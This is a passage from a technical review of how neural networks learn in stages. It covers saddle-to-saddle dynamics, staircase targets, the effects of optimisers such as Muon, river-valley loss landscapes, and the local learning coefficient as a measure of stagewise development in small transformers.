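A network with a single hidden unit can represent only one of the two modes. From small random weights, the unit's weights along the strong mode grow like $e^{3t}$ and those along the weak mode like $e^t$, so the unit learns the strong mode and the loss settles at 0.5. That point is a saddle in the wider network but a minimum in this one. With too few units, the network never learns the weak mode, but it doesn't overwrite what it has learned.

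The unit can overwrite what it has learned if it learns the weak mode first. With only the weak mode learned, the loss is 4.5 and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −2, so any trace of the strong mode grows. The strong mode gradually replaces the weak one, and the loss falls to 0.5 with no ridge to cross. Few starting points lead to this exchange, because the weights along the strong mode would have to start smaller than roughly the cube of those along the weak mode, for example below 0.00003 when the weak-mode weights start at 0.03. In this network, gradient flow almost always learns the strong mode first and then keeps it.

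### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang and colleagues give a more general account that also covers nonlinear networks. They use "unit" for a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, and they measure the complexity of a solution by the number of units needed to express it.

When a network with one hidden unit is trained until its gradient is zero, some loss usually remains, because one unit can rarely fit the data. A two-unit network can compute the same function. One way to build it is to copy the unit and divide its outgoing weight between the copies. Another, if the activation function outputs zero when its input is zero, is to add a unit whose weights are all zero. Either way, every gradient in the wider network is equal or proportional to one in the narrow network, so it is also zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any number of units and, by repetition,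 in any number of layers. They build on constructions that Fukumizu and Amari published in 2000.

The best solution of a narrow network is also a point of zero gradient in every wider network of the same design. In the wider network it is usually a saddle point, because adjusting the extra unit's weights can lower the loss. This is a theorem for deep linear networks and holds for others under mild conditions. Where those conditions fail, the point may be a local minimum, and training can get stuck there.

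Invariant manifolds connect the saddles. These are surfaces that gradient flow never leaves once it is exactly on them. Examples include the sets of weights where two units are identical or where one unit's weights are all zero. On these surfaces, a wide network computes only what a narrower one could. Zhang and colleagues call the narrower network's width the effective width, and each additional duplicate or zero-weight unit lowers it by one.

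A step of learning starts with the weights near a saddle where the effective width is, say, one. A small disturbance breaks exactly one condition, for instance by giving a silent unit non-zero weights. Gradient flow then carries the weights along the manifold of effective width two, towards another point where the gradient is zero. If two units can't fit the data either, this point is another saddle, and the process repeats.

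Such routes provably exist, but there is no general proof that training follows them from an ordinary small random start. Zhang and colleagues call their arguments that it does heuristic, because the arguments rely on approximations that hold near each saddle. They work out the details only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights.

In the two-mode example, learning breaks one relationship among the weights, as in this theory, and adds another, as in the 2023 account. Before the second drop, $u_2 = v_2 = 0$ holds almost exactly. The drop replaces that condition with $u_2v_2 = 1$. The new condition comes from the task, whereas the old one comes from the architecture, and gradient descent would preserve it on any data if it held exactly.

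Researchers don't yet know whether Zhang and colleagues have found all the conditions that an architecture preserves, or whether particular datasets add more. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, answer the first question for generic two-layer networks with one output and a smooth (analytic), non-polynomial activation function. They prove that every manifold that is invariant for all datasets and loss functions comes from a symmetry, such as swapping two units. The proof doesn't extend to ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It also doesn't cover data-dependent relationships, which are the ones that matter for a circuit's survival.

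Under these theorems, a network can learn in distinct stages and still change its earliest circuit, because a unit need not keep its weights when another one joins it. In a linear network, the best rank-one approximation is part of the best rank-two approximation, so the network can add the new mode without changing the old one. A ReLU network has no such guarantee. Each of its units bends the function at one place, and a network with one effective unit may put its bend at a compromise between two that the target needs, then have to move it once a second unit is available. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) mention a related possibility in their review of shallow networks, where units form groups that act alike and a later step can either add a new group or split an existing one in two.

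### How one part gets ahead

Small starting weights explain why a network begins near a saddle, but not why one part grows much sooner than the rest. Zhang and colleagues identify two causes, one in the data and one in the starting weights.

In linear networks, the data makes some modes grow faster than others. Near the saddle at zero, the weights grow exponentially along each mode, at a rate equal to the mode's singular value. If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, then by the time the strongest mode reaches a size of order one, the next has reached only about $\varepsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the approximate equations that hold near the saddle. In the two-mode example, $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.03$ and the exponent is 2/3, which gives weights of about 0.1 and a strength of about 0.01 for the weak mode, compared with 0.014 in the table.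 All the hidden units grow and line up along the same mode, so the weight matrices gain one rank at a time.

In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, a unit that starts with larger weights increases its lead over the others during training. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, in which a weight's growth rate increases with its size. Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.005. When the larger one reaches 1, at $t = 99$, the smaller one has only reached 0.0099. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the smaller one would have been at 0.5 when the larger one reached 1. The twofold lead becomes a hundredfold lead, so one unit forms while the others stay near zero, and the resulting weights are sparse. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, belongs to this class and learns one head at a time.

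The two causes lead to different predictions about width. Extra hidden units make little difference to a linear network, provided it has enough for all the modes, because the modes determine the pace of learning. In linear self-attention, extra heads shorten the plateaus. Each head adds random starting values, and the more values there are, the closer together the largest ones lie, so the next head to learn is less far behind. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues match both predictions.

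They conjecture that the race between units of higher than quadratic order is at least as uneven as the race between quadratic units, and a simulation with cubic units fits this conjecture.

### Early parts that make later ones learnable

Learning the strong mode in the two-mode example does nothing for the weak one, which would have formed at the same time without it. In other tasks the early parts do help. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study functions of many inputs that depend on only a few of them, without the network being told which. Each of the $d$ inputs is +1 or −1 at random. Compare two targets built from the same four relevant inputs:

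$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

The left-hand target is the product of four inputs. Any three of them give no information about the answer, so the network has to learn all four at once. At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with the relevant inputs is only of order $d^{-3/2}$, or about a thousandth when $d = 100$. The right-hand target is called a staircase. Its term $z_1$ is correlated with the answer by itself, so the network can find that input right away.

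A single hidden unit shows why learning $z_1$ then makes $z_2$ easier to learn. Suppose the unit computes $\sigma(w_1z_1 + w_2z_2)$, with both weights near zero. A small increase in $w_2$ changes the output by the same multiple of $z_2$ whether $z_1$ is +1 or −1, so it can't contribute to the product $z_1z_2$. Once $w_1$ is large, the slope of the activation function generally differs between those two cases, so the same increase in $w_2$ adds some $z_1z_2$ to the output. This lowers the loss, so $w_2$ has a substantial gradient. Learning $z_2$ makes $z_3$ easier to learn in the same way.

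Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz measure the difficulty of such a target by its leap, which is the largest number of new inputs that any one term brings in when the terms are arranged in the most favourable order. The staircase has leap 1 and the plain product has leap 4. The target $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$ brings in one, two and then four new inputs, so its leap is also 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about $d^{k-1}$ steps for a target of leap $k$, and about $d$ steps when the leap is 1. For targets with six relevant inputs, the conjecture gives these step counts, ignoring constants and logarithms:

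| Target | Leap | Steps | With $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 6 | $d^5$ | 10,000,000,000 |
| $z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + \dots + z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |

One intermediate term saves a factor of a million. This result resembles Vaintrob and Rimsky's argument that two 10-parameter circuits are easier to find than one 15-parameter solution, but it is more rigorous. Here, the early circuit also makes the later one easier to find, in addition to lowering the loss, so which circuits are easy to find depends on what the network has already learned.

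Abbe and colleagues trained a simulated network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units on a target with four terms, which added one, four, four and five new inputs. The network learned the terms in that order, with plateaus in between. The first term took roughly $d$ steps, the middle two roughly $d^3$ each, and the last roughly $d^4$.

The theorems cover much less than the conjecture. They apply to two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and normally distributed inputs, and to targets made of nested products. Training uses a fresh example at every step, proceeds one layer at a time, and keeps the first layer's weights within fixed bounds. The team proved the saddle-to-saddle pattern only when each leap is larger than the one before, and whether it holds when leaps get smaller is open. For leap 1, the same researchers, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, had a sharper result a year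 earlier in *The merged-staircase property* (2022). They asked which targets very wide two-layer networks can learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. A leap of 1 is necessary and, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, sufficient.

Staircases also suggest why some early circuits might last. Every later term uses the weights on $z_1$, so a network that lost those weights would lose the later terms too. In the proved case, the suitable hidden units end their first stage of training with large weights on all the relevant inputs, including the earliest. This is only weak evidence about ordinary training, because the second layer is frozen during this stage and the algorithm limits how far the weights can move.

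### When the steps disappear

Large random starting weights are the most common reason this pattern disappears. If both modes in the two-mode example start at 0.1, the strong mode reaches half strength at time 0.56 and the weak one at 1.10. The weak mode is a quarter learned when the strong one is half learned, and the loss falls smoothly. Researchers call the extreme case the lazy or kernel regime. Bantzis and colleagues describe it as a regime where a linear approximation around the starting weights accounts for all of training, and the loss along the path is approximately convex, with no saddles.

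The change is gradual. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, networks with intermediate starting weights had less pronounced plateaus but still learned solutions in roughly increasing order of complexity. A network can therefore learn in order without visible steps in the loss.

Whether a network learns one part at a time depends on how close its initial weights are to an invariant manifold, not strictly on how small they are. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. The loss dropped at once, since there was no saddle nearby, and then went through the usual plateaus and sudden drops.

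When the singular values are equal, a linear network learns its modes together rather than in steps, even if its weights start small. Two modes of strength 3 would both reach half strength at time 1.33. Modes of strength 3 and 2.9 would reach it at 1.33 and 1.37, a gap far too short to produce a plateau. When Zhang and colleagues made all the singular values equal, only the initial plateau remained, and the network went straight from an effective width of zero to the full width. Linear self-attention kept its plateaus because they come from unequal starting weights. The result for linear networks might explain the pairs and triples of circuits that troubled Vaintrob and Rimsky, since circuits of nearly equal strength should form together. Nobody has checked whether their circuits have nearly equal strengths.

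Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve, probably don't show saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a tanh network starts out like a linear one and its units line up in a single direction. Aligned units act as one unit in a linear or ReLU network, but not in a tanh network, because tanh of twice a number is not twice the tanh of that number. The aligned weights therefore don't lie on an invariant manifold of effective width one, and nothing directs the network towards the next saddle.

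Finally, there are no intermediate stages if one unit can already do the whole task, as in a linear network with a single output.

### Deeper networks

The theorems about embedded saddles and invariant manifolds hold at any depth, but the analysis of the motion between them covers only two layers, except in deep linear networks. If the layers start aligned and equal in size, the strength of each mode in a linear network of $L$ layers follows $da/dt = L\,a^{2-2/L}(s - a)$, as Jacobs and Burkholz note. Depth makes small weights grow even more slowly, which lengthens the plateaus. With three layers, the modes of strength 3 and 1 reach half strength at times of about 3.1 and 9.1, compared with 1.33 and 3.45 for two layers.

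In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove a similar law for deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The time to leave the initial saddle depends on how many layers start with small weights of size $\varepsilon$, and the total number of layers affects only the constants. The time grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with two such layers and like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ with $r \ge 3$ of them. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, those factors are about 5 for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four.

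Their other main result counts against the idea that networks always learn one part at a time. When a network has a single output and the target contains several nonlinear features, the features leave the saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and the inputs. This agrees with the single-output exception for linear networks, because a smooth network is nearly linear close to the saddle. Their law covers only this initial escape and requires some linear correlation between inputs and answers, which the plain product of four inputs lacks.

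Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse, because ReLU has a corner at zero and no linear approximation there. Bantzis and colleagues prove that, in the direction of fastest escape from the saddle where all weights are zero, the weight matrices of the later layers are close to rank one and ReLU has almost no effect in those layers. The ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its second largest grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the layer's position, so the guarantee strengthens slowly with depth. They also construct a dataset for which the first layer has rank two, so even the simplest start may need a more complex layer near the input.

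Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that after this escape, training visits a series of saddles with increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions the network's function can pass through between input and output. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that in deep networks, whether a layer is linear or quadratic in the weights of its own units will still predict whether modes or units separate. Their simulations of several deep networks fit this conjecture, but they don't know which layers of a transformer would gain units at each step.

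### What the optimiser changes

Most of these results assume gradient flow on the full data. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied plain SGD in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* and found that the noise from random batches doesn't seem to fundamentally alter the pattern. The fluctuations along a mode are largest before the network has completely learned it, so they carry information about progress. The derivation assumes aligned and balanced weights, but the results held qualitatively in experiments without that assumption.

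Muon makes a larger difference. It sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1, so weak modes get as large an update as strong ones. Rhee and colleagues calculate that, for a single pair of weights, both grow at constant speed regardless of the target's strength. In the two-mode example, with time scaled so that the weights grow by 1 per unit, both modes reach a strength of 1 at $t = 0.97$. The weak mode is then complete and the loss is 2, while the strong mode keeps growing until it finishes at $t = 1.70$. The weak mode therefore finishes first, reversing the earlier order, and the loss has no plateau.

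Under Muon, the weights also don't settle in a valley as they do under gradient descent. Muon's steps have a fixed size, so the weights hop back and forth across the valley floor until the experimenter reduces the step size. Rhee and colleagues support these claims with calculations and experiments but say they have not proved them rigorously.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* extends the contrast to linear attention, where gradient flow learns one head at a time and an idealised Muon learns all the heads together. It also reports that learning them together can have a drawback. In one experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on steps of −2, which were not in the training data, the network trained with SGD did almost as well as on steps of 2, while the network trained with Muon did poorly. The Muon network used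 its two heads more evenly, whereas the SGD network relied mostly on one. Learning in sequence may help a network reuse one circuit for related tasks, though these networks are tiny, and the paper leaves open what happens at larger scale.

The question matters in practice because *To Use or not to Use Muon* lists the language model DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with Muon. Jacobs and Burkholz argue that such training may be more sequential than the idealised theory suggests, because it uses small random batches. Muon's update depends on the direction of the gradient but not its size. When noise is much larger than the gradient, the update's direction becomes partly random, and it is correct more often when the gradient is stronger. Averaged over many batches, the update is then roughly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

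In Jacobs and Burkholz's simplified model, strong modes are learned first, but the separation is weak. The model's equation is $da/dt = \sqrt{a}\,(s - a)$. For strengths of 3 and 1 and the usual start of 0.001, the modes are half learned at times 1.00 and 1.70. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one is about 24% learned, compared with 1.4% under gradient flow. Adding layers to the model increases the separation. Their simulations with real batches showed clearer delays than the model, possibly because the model's noise is the same in all directions and real batch noise is not.

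Noise of this kind doesn't always restore the benefits of sequential learning. In another experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, a linear network had to translate seven input formats into seven output formats through a shared layer, but was trained on only two output formats for each input format. With SGD, the network learned a solution that worked for every combination, while with the idealised Muon, which also used random batches, it memorised the combinations in the training data. In vision transformers and language models, Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches gave internal representations a lower effective rank. Stepwise learning would produce a low rank, but other processes could too.

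## Depth, width and slope of a valley

Vaintrob and Rimsky expect a network that is short of weights to leave shallow valleys for deeper ones. "Deeper" can mean several things here, and a formula for the loss near the floor of a valley keeps them apart:

$$L(x, y) = h + \tfrac12 c\,x^2 - s\,y$$

Here $x$ is the position across the valley and $y$ the position along it. The number $h$ sets how low the floor lies, and therefore the valley's depth, which is how far the loss falls when a network enters it. The curvature $c$ sets the width. The strip where the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ of the floor is $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon/c}$ across, so quadrupling the curvature halves the width. The slope $s$ is the rate at which the floor descends. Depth, width and slope can vary independently.

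The gradient of this loss is $(cx, -s)$, which doesn't contain $h$. The height of the valley floor therefore has no direct effect on gradient descent, which reaches a low floor only if the loss slopes down toward it.

### Progress hidden by the walls

The learning rate multiplies the gradient to give the size of each training step. A common schedule lowers it gradually along a cosine curve, over a number of steps that developers fix in advance. An alternative called warmup-stable-decay (WSD) keeps it high and constant for most of training, then lowers it quickly at the end. With WSD, the loss stays above that of a cosine run during the constant phase, drops sharply when the learning rate falls, and often ends up lower than the cosine run's.

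In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this curve with a river valley. The river is a line through weight space on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. Every other direction leads up a steep hillside. Noise from small batches keeps pushing the weights up the hillsides, and a high learning rate makes these bounces larger but also moves the weights downstream faster. Wen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the loss is approximately the height of the river plus a term proportional to the current learning rate. Progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates so far.

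To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, let $h = 3$, $c = 10$ and $s = 0.1$ in the formula above, and let the batches add random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the gradient across the valley. One run uses a learning rate of 0.1 and another uses 0.01.

| Run | Height of floor | Added by bouncing | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rate, 100 steps | 2.90 | 0.20 | 3.10 |
| Low rate, 100 steps | 2.99 | 0.01 | 3.00 |
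| High rate for 100 steps, then low for 20 | 2.90 | 0.01 | 2.91 |
| Low rate, 120 steps | 2.99 | 0.01 | 3.00 |

After 100 steps, the high-rate run has a higher loss than the low-rate run, although it has moved ten times as far along the valley. Lowering its learning rate for 20 steps then reduces its loss by 0.19, while the loss at the valley floor falls by only 0.002.

A sharp drop in the loss curve does not necessarily mean that a new circuit has formed, because a change in the learning rate can also cause one. The network can also learn steadily while the loss stays flat. At a high learning rate, the weights are partway up a valley wall most of the time, so the relationship that defines an early circuit holds only approximately.

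To look for the valley directly, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text, took checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss along the straight line between them. With a constant learning rate, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite hillsides. When they instead lowered the rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second. Both results fit the river valley. However, the dip is evidence only of bouncing, not of a sloping floor, because noisy training in a plain bowl would also produce one.

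Wen and colleagues also tested the theory's implication that the weights keep moving downstream while the learning rate falls. To train for longer under ordinary WSD, developers return to the checkpoint from before the decay. The researchers instead continued from the decayed checkpoint and raised the rate again. On models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, this did slightly better than ordinary WSD for the same amount of computation, except in the smallest experiment. It also beat two consecutive cosine cycles, by 0.04 in loss on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Both schedules raise the learning rate halfway through, so the rise alone cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that a long period at a low rate leaves a model less suitable for further training.

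The theorems rest on strong assumptions, namely that there is only one flat direction and that a clear gap separates its curvature from all the others. For SGD, they also assume that the river is straight and that the noise acts only across it. By Cooper's theorem, an overparametrised network has many flat directions at zero loss, so the one-dimensional version can't describe such a network exactly. Wen and colleagues define a river with more dimensions but leave the proof of how training moves along it to future work.

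They also suggest where the steep and flat directions come from. In an artificial language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and a model has to predict a resident's name from the city. At the best weights, the total curvature of a city's loss is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the frequency of name $j$. This equals the chance that two random residents have different names. It is about 0.02 for a city where 99% of people are called Ken and nine other names share the rest. For a city with ten equally common names it is 0.9, or 45 times as much. The flat directions along the river therefore correspond to nearly certain answers, while the steep hillsides correspond to uncertain ones.

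When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, lowering the learning rate helped more for cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.39. For cities whose names were nearly certain, lowering the rate gave a slightly higher average loss than keeping it constant. If ordinary text behaves similarly, a network learns facts while the loss appears flat, and the late drop in loss mostly reflects better-calibrated guesses. But a moderate correlation on one artificial dataset is weak evidence for this.

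### Steep directions and flat ones

In the river-valley picture, progress happens along the flattest directions, whereas earlier evidence seemed to place it in the steepest. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the few steepest directions of the Hessian, one for each class in the data. This space also changes little over long periods. These findings suggested that a digit classifier with perhaps millions of weights learns in about ten dimensions.

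Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested that conclusion by removing parts of each training step. They used a simple network on 5,000 digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs and a transformer on 1,000 sentences. They first trained each with SGD until the steep part made up about 95% of the gradient's length. When they then kept only the steep part of each update, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they instead removed the steep part, training went as well as before, even though most of each update was missing. The effect also appeared before the last stage of training, since the convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy and the transformer 69% when they changed the updates.

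At low learning rates, batch noise makes the gradient point in the steep directions. When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the full data, the gradient almost immediately stopped pointing in those directions, and it pointed there again as soon as they switched back. They illustrate this with the loss $\tfrac12(1000x^2 + y^2)$. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so nearly all of it points along $x$, but $x$ contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while $y$ contributes 0.125. A step along $x$ corrects a small displacement that the next batch will recreate, so lasting reductions in the loss come from moving along $y$.

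They got the same result at high learning rates, where gradient descent oscillates across the valley even without noise, and with several other optimisers, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On the transformer, they measured the ratio of step size to gradient size in the steep directions and in the flat ones. With plain gradient descent, the ratio was 0.01 in both. With Adam and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, it averaged 2.66 in the flat directions and close to zero in the steep ones. They argue that this partly explains why Adam trains quickly.

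Two later papers examine how each part of the update affects speed and stability. *BSFA* (2025) reports an experiment that scaled the two parts separately. Changing the flat part markedly affected how fast the loss fell, while changing the steep part mainly affected how smoothly it fell. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports training without the steep part from the first step onward. Accuracy often matched or exceeded that of SGD on a small set of photographs, but training frequently diverged at higher learning rates. The steep part therefore contributes little progress but probably keeps the weights near the valley floor.

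However, some flat directions aren't useful. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how much training magnifies or shrinks a small change in the starting weights. Along most directions, training hardly alters the change. When the researchers confined SGD to these directions, it needed around 4,000 dimensions to make any progress, compared with about 300 among the directions where training shrinks a change. This paper and Song and colleagues both call the majority of directions the "bulk", but they define it differently, so their results don't conflict. Both results are consistent with a valley floor that is level in most directions and slopes in some.

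The two-mode linear network also fits Song and colleagues' result. On the plateau between its two drops, the steepest direction leads up the wall of the valley for the strong mode, which the network has already learned. The network next learns the weak mode, which grows along the direction of negative curvature. Song and colleagues would count this direction as part of the bulk. This link between steep directions and learned modes also suggests why Vaintrob and Rimsky could use steep directions to damage one of two finished circuits. None of the experiments with real networks followed individual circuits, so they can't confirm that new circuits generally form this way.

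### Low-loss regions as wedges

*Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Stanislav Fort and Stanislaw Jastrzebski, 2019) models the low-loss regions as high-dimensional wedges, which are long in most directions and narrow in a few. In the paper's toy version, the loss at any point is the distance from that point to the nearest wedge.

Wedges like these usually intersect. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, for example, two flat 950-dimensional surfaces generally intersect in a 900-dimensional region. The model could therefore explain the low-loss paths that researchers had found between separately trained networks. Fort and Jastrzebski also used it to predict that such paths would connect whole groups of solutions.

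The wedges resemble the crossing surfaces of the 2023 account, but each wedge is already a complete solution. Where two wedges cross, the loss is no lower than on either one, unlike in a joint valley, so gradient descent on a wedge is not driven toward the crossing.

### Measuring width with λ

The most developed measure of width is the local learning coefficient, written λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A lower λ means a wider region, because the volume shrinks more slowly. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by about $2^{\lambda}$, which is 1,024 when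 λ is 10 and about a billion when λ is 30.

When the loss is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory at the University of Melbourne, gives an example with ten weights in his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. A sum of ten squares has λ = 5, and a sum of eight squares, which leaves two weights free, has λ = 4. Each independent requirement on the weights therefore adds ½ to λ. In the three-weight example, λ is ½ for the first circuit's term alone and 1 for both terms together.

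Unlike curvature, λ stays the same when a valley's walls become ten times steeper and the valley narrows, because λ depends only on how fast the volume shrinks. λ can also distinguish directions that the Hessian can't. A term $x^4$ adds ¼ to λ, while a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, although the Hessian's eigenvalue is zero in both cases.

Singular learning theory uses λ to predict which region a Bayesian would favour. A Bayesian starts with a probability for every weight setting and updates it as data arrive, which gives the posterior distribution. After $n$ examples, a setting with average loss $L$ has its starting probability multiplied by $e^{-nL}$. Only settings within about $1/n$ of a valley's lowest loss still count for much, and they fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The valley's total share is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm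 of this share is the free energy:

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

The valley with the lower free energy contains more of the posterior probability. For example, valley A might have $L = 0.50$ and λ = 10, and valley B might have $L = 0.49$ and λ = 30. B is slightly deeper but much narrower.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 697 | A |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,176 | A |
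| 19,800 | 9,999 | 9,999 | about equal |
| 40,000 | 20,106 | 19,918 | B |

The two are equal when $0.01n = 20 \ln n$, at about $n = 19{,}800$. Below that number, A is favored because its extra width outweighs its higher loss, and above it B is favored. The odds change quickly near the crossing point because probabilities depend exponentially on the free energy. At 19,000 examples they are about 1,100 to 1 for A, and at 21,000 they are about 57,000 to 1 for B. The formula omits smaller terms, which would move the crossing point somewhat.

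### A posterior is not a training path

These stages resemble those in the 2023 account, with a simple solution first and a more complicated, more accurate one later. But the free energy describes how probability shifts between valleys as the number of examples grows, not how one set of weights moves during training. The posterior can shift from A to B no matter how high the ridge between them is. Gradient descent has to follow a path from A to B, and the formula includes neither the ridge nor the slope of either valley floor.

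The two theories can favour different solutions, as in the earlier choice between two 10-parameter circuits and one indivisible 15-parameter solution with the same loss. If each parameter contributes one squared term to the loss, λ is 10 for the pair and 7.5 for the single solution. The posterior then favours the single solution by a factor of $n^{2.5}$, which is ten billion for 10,000 examples. Vaintrob and Rimsky, however, expect gradient descent to find the pair.

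Murfet concedes to Filan that moving from Bayesian learning to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step," but says one can assume the two processes are similar, derive predictions and test them. He adds that even for Bayesian learning, the formula holds only when $n$ is large, and terms it omits could prevent the sudden switches. He thinks it is an open question whether such switches matter in very large models.

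Some evidence supports the assumption. In 2023, Chen and colleagues studied small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They found that both Bayesian learning and SGD switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and that estimates of λ changed suddenly at the same time. Mingard and his team found that SGD and random sampling reach particular functions about equally often. This also supports a link, although it concerns where training ends and not how it gets there.

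### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), who report Chen's result in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, also tested the idea in transformers. They estimated λ at many checkpoints of two small networks. One was a language model with two attention layers, no MLP blocks and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and was trained on a regression task. Each input contained example pairs from a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next answer.

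To estimate λ, the researchers ran a noisy version of gradient descent from a checkpoint, with a penalty that kept it nearby, and measured how far the loss rose on average above its value at the checkpoint. A small rise means that the surrounding region is wide. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, and only then looked for changes in the networks' behaviour.

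| Network and stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token start to form; λ falls |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |
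| Language 5 | from 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; λ falls |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | Continues to get worse on those inputs; λ falls |
| Regression 5 | from 320,000 | No significant change found |

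The boundaries came from λ alone, so their match with changes in behaviour is evidence that λ detects something real. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression network, statistics based on the Hessian did not show the same clear boundaries. The heads that later formed the induction circuit were already starting to read and write the same parts of the network's internal signal in stage 2, before any measurable change in what they attended to, so a boundary doesn't mark when a circuit begins.

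Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of how networks develop don't account for the stages in which λ falls. In both saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the 2023 account, solutions become more complex with each step, so λ should rise as long as the earlier relationships hold. The free energy formula allows λ to fall, since a lower λ at the same loss gives a lower free energy, but it doesn't predict when this will happen.

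The fall in λ has a partial explanation in the regression network. During stages 3 and 4, many of the multipliers in its final normalisation step, which rescales the internal signal, shrank to zero. The output then depended on only a few dimensions, so many other weights could vary without affecting it. Meanwhile, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A fall in λ therefore does not imply that training has overwritten the main circuit, though this network did lose some of its earlier behaviour. The team has no firm explanation for stage 3 of the language model, but suggests that interactions between heads may be involved.

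All these values are estimates of a quantity defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The researchers don't claim that changes in λ cause the changes in behaviour, or that other transformers go through the same stages.

### What λ can miss

A circuit can also move without any change in λ. In the earlier two-unit network that doubles a number, the loss is proportional to $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 - 2)^2$. This is a single square, so λ is ½ whether unit 1 does all the doubling, the units share it, or unit 2 does it all. Unit 1 can therefore lose the early circuit completely while λ and the network's behaviour stay the same. In a larger network, losing one circuit while gaining another of the same size could also leave λ roughly unchanged.

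So a change in λ shows that the shape of the low-loss region has changed, but not which circuit is responsible. Measuring λ for separate parts of a network narrows this down. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did this for the same kind of two-layer language model. They let only one attention head's weights vary and held all other weights fixed.

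The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the types of head they had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads with a high λ tended to have memorised many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. Heads with a low λ followed simpler rules, such as closing an open bracket. Wang and colleagues trust the order of these values more than the values themselves, because nobody knows the true λ of a transformer.

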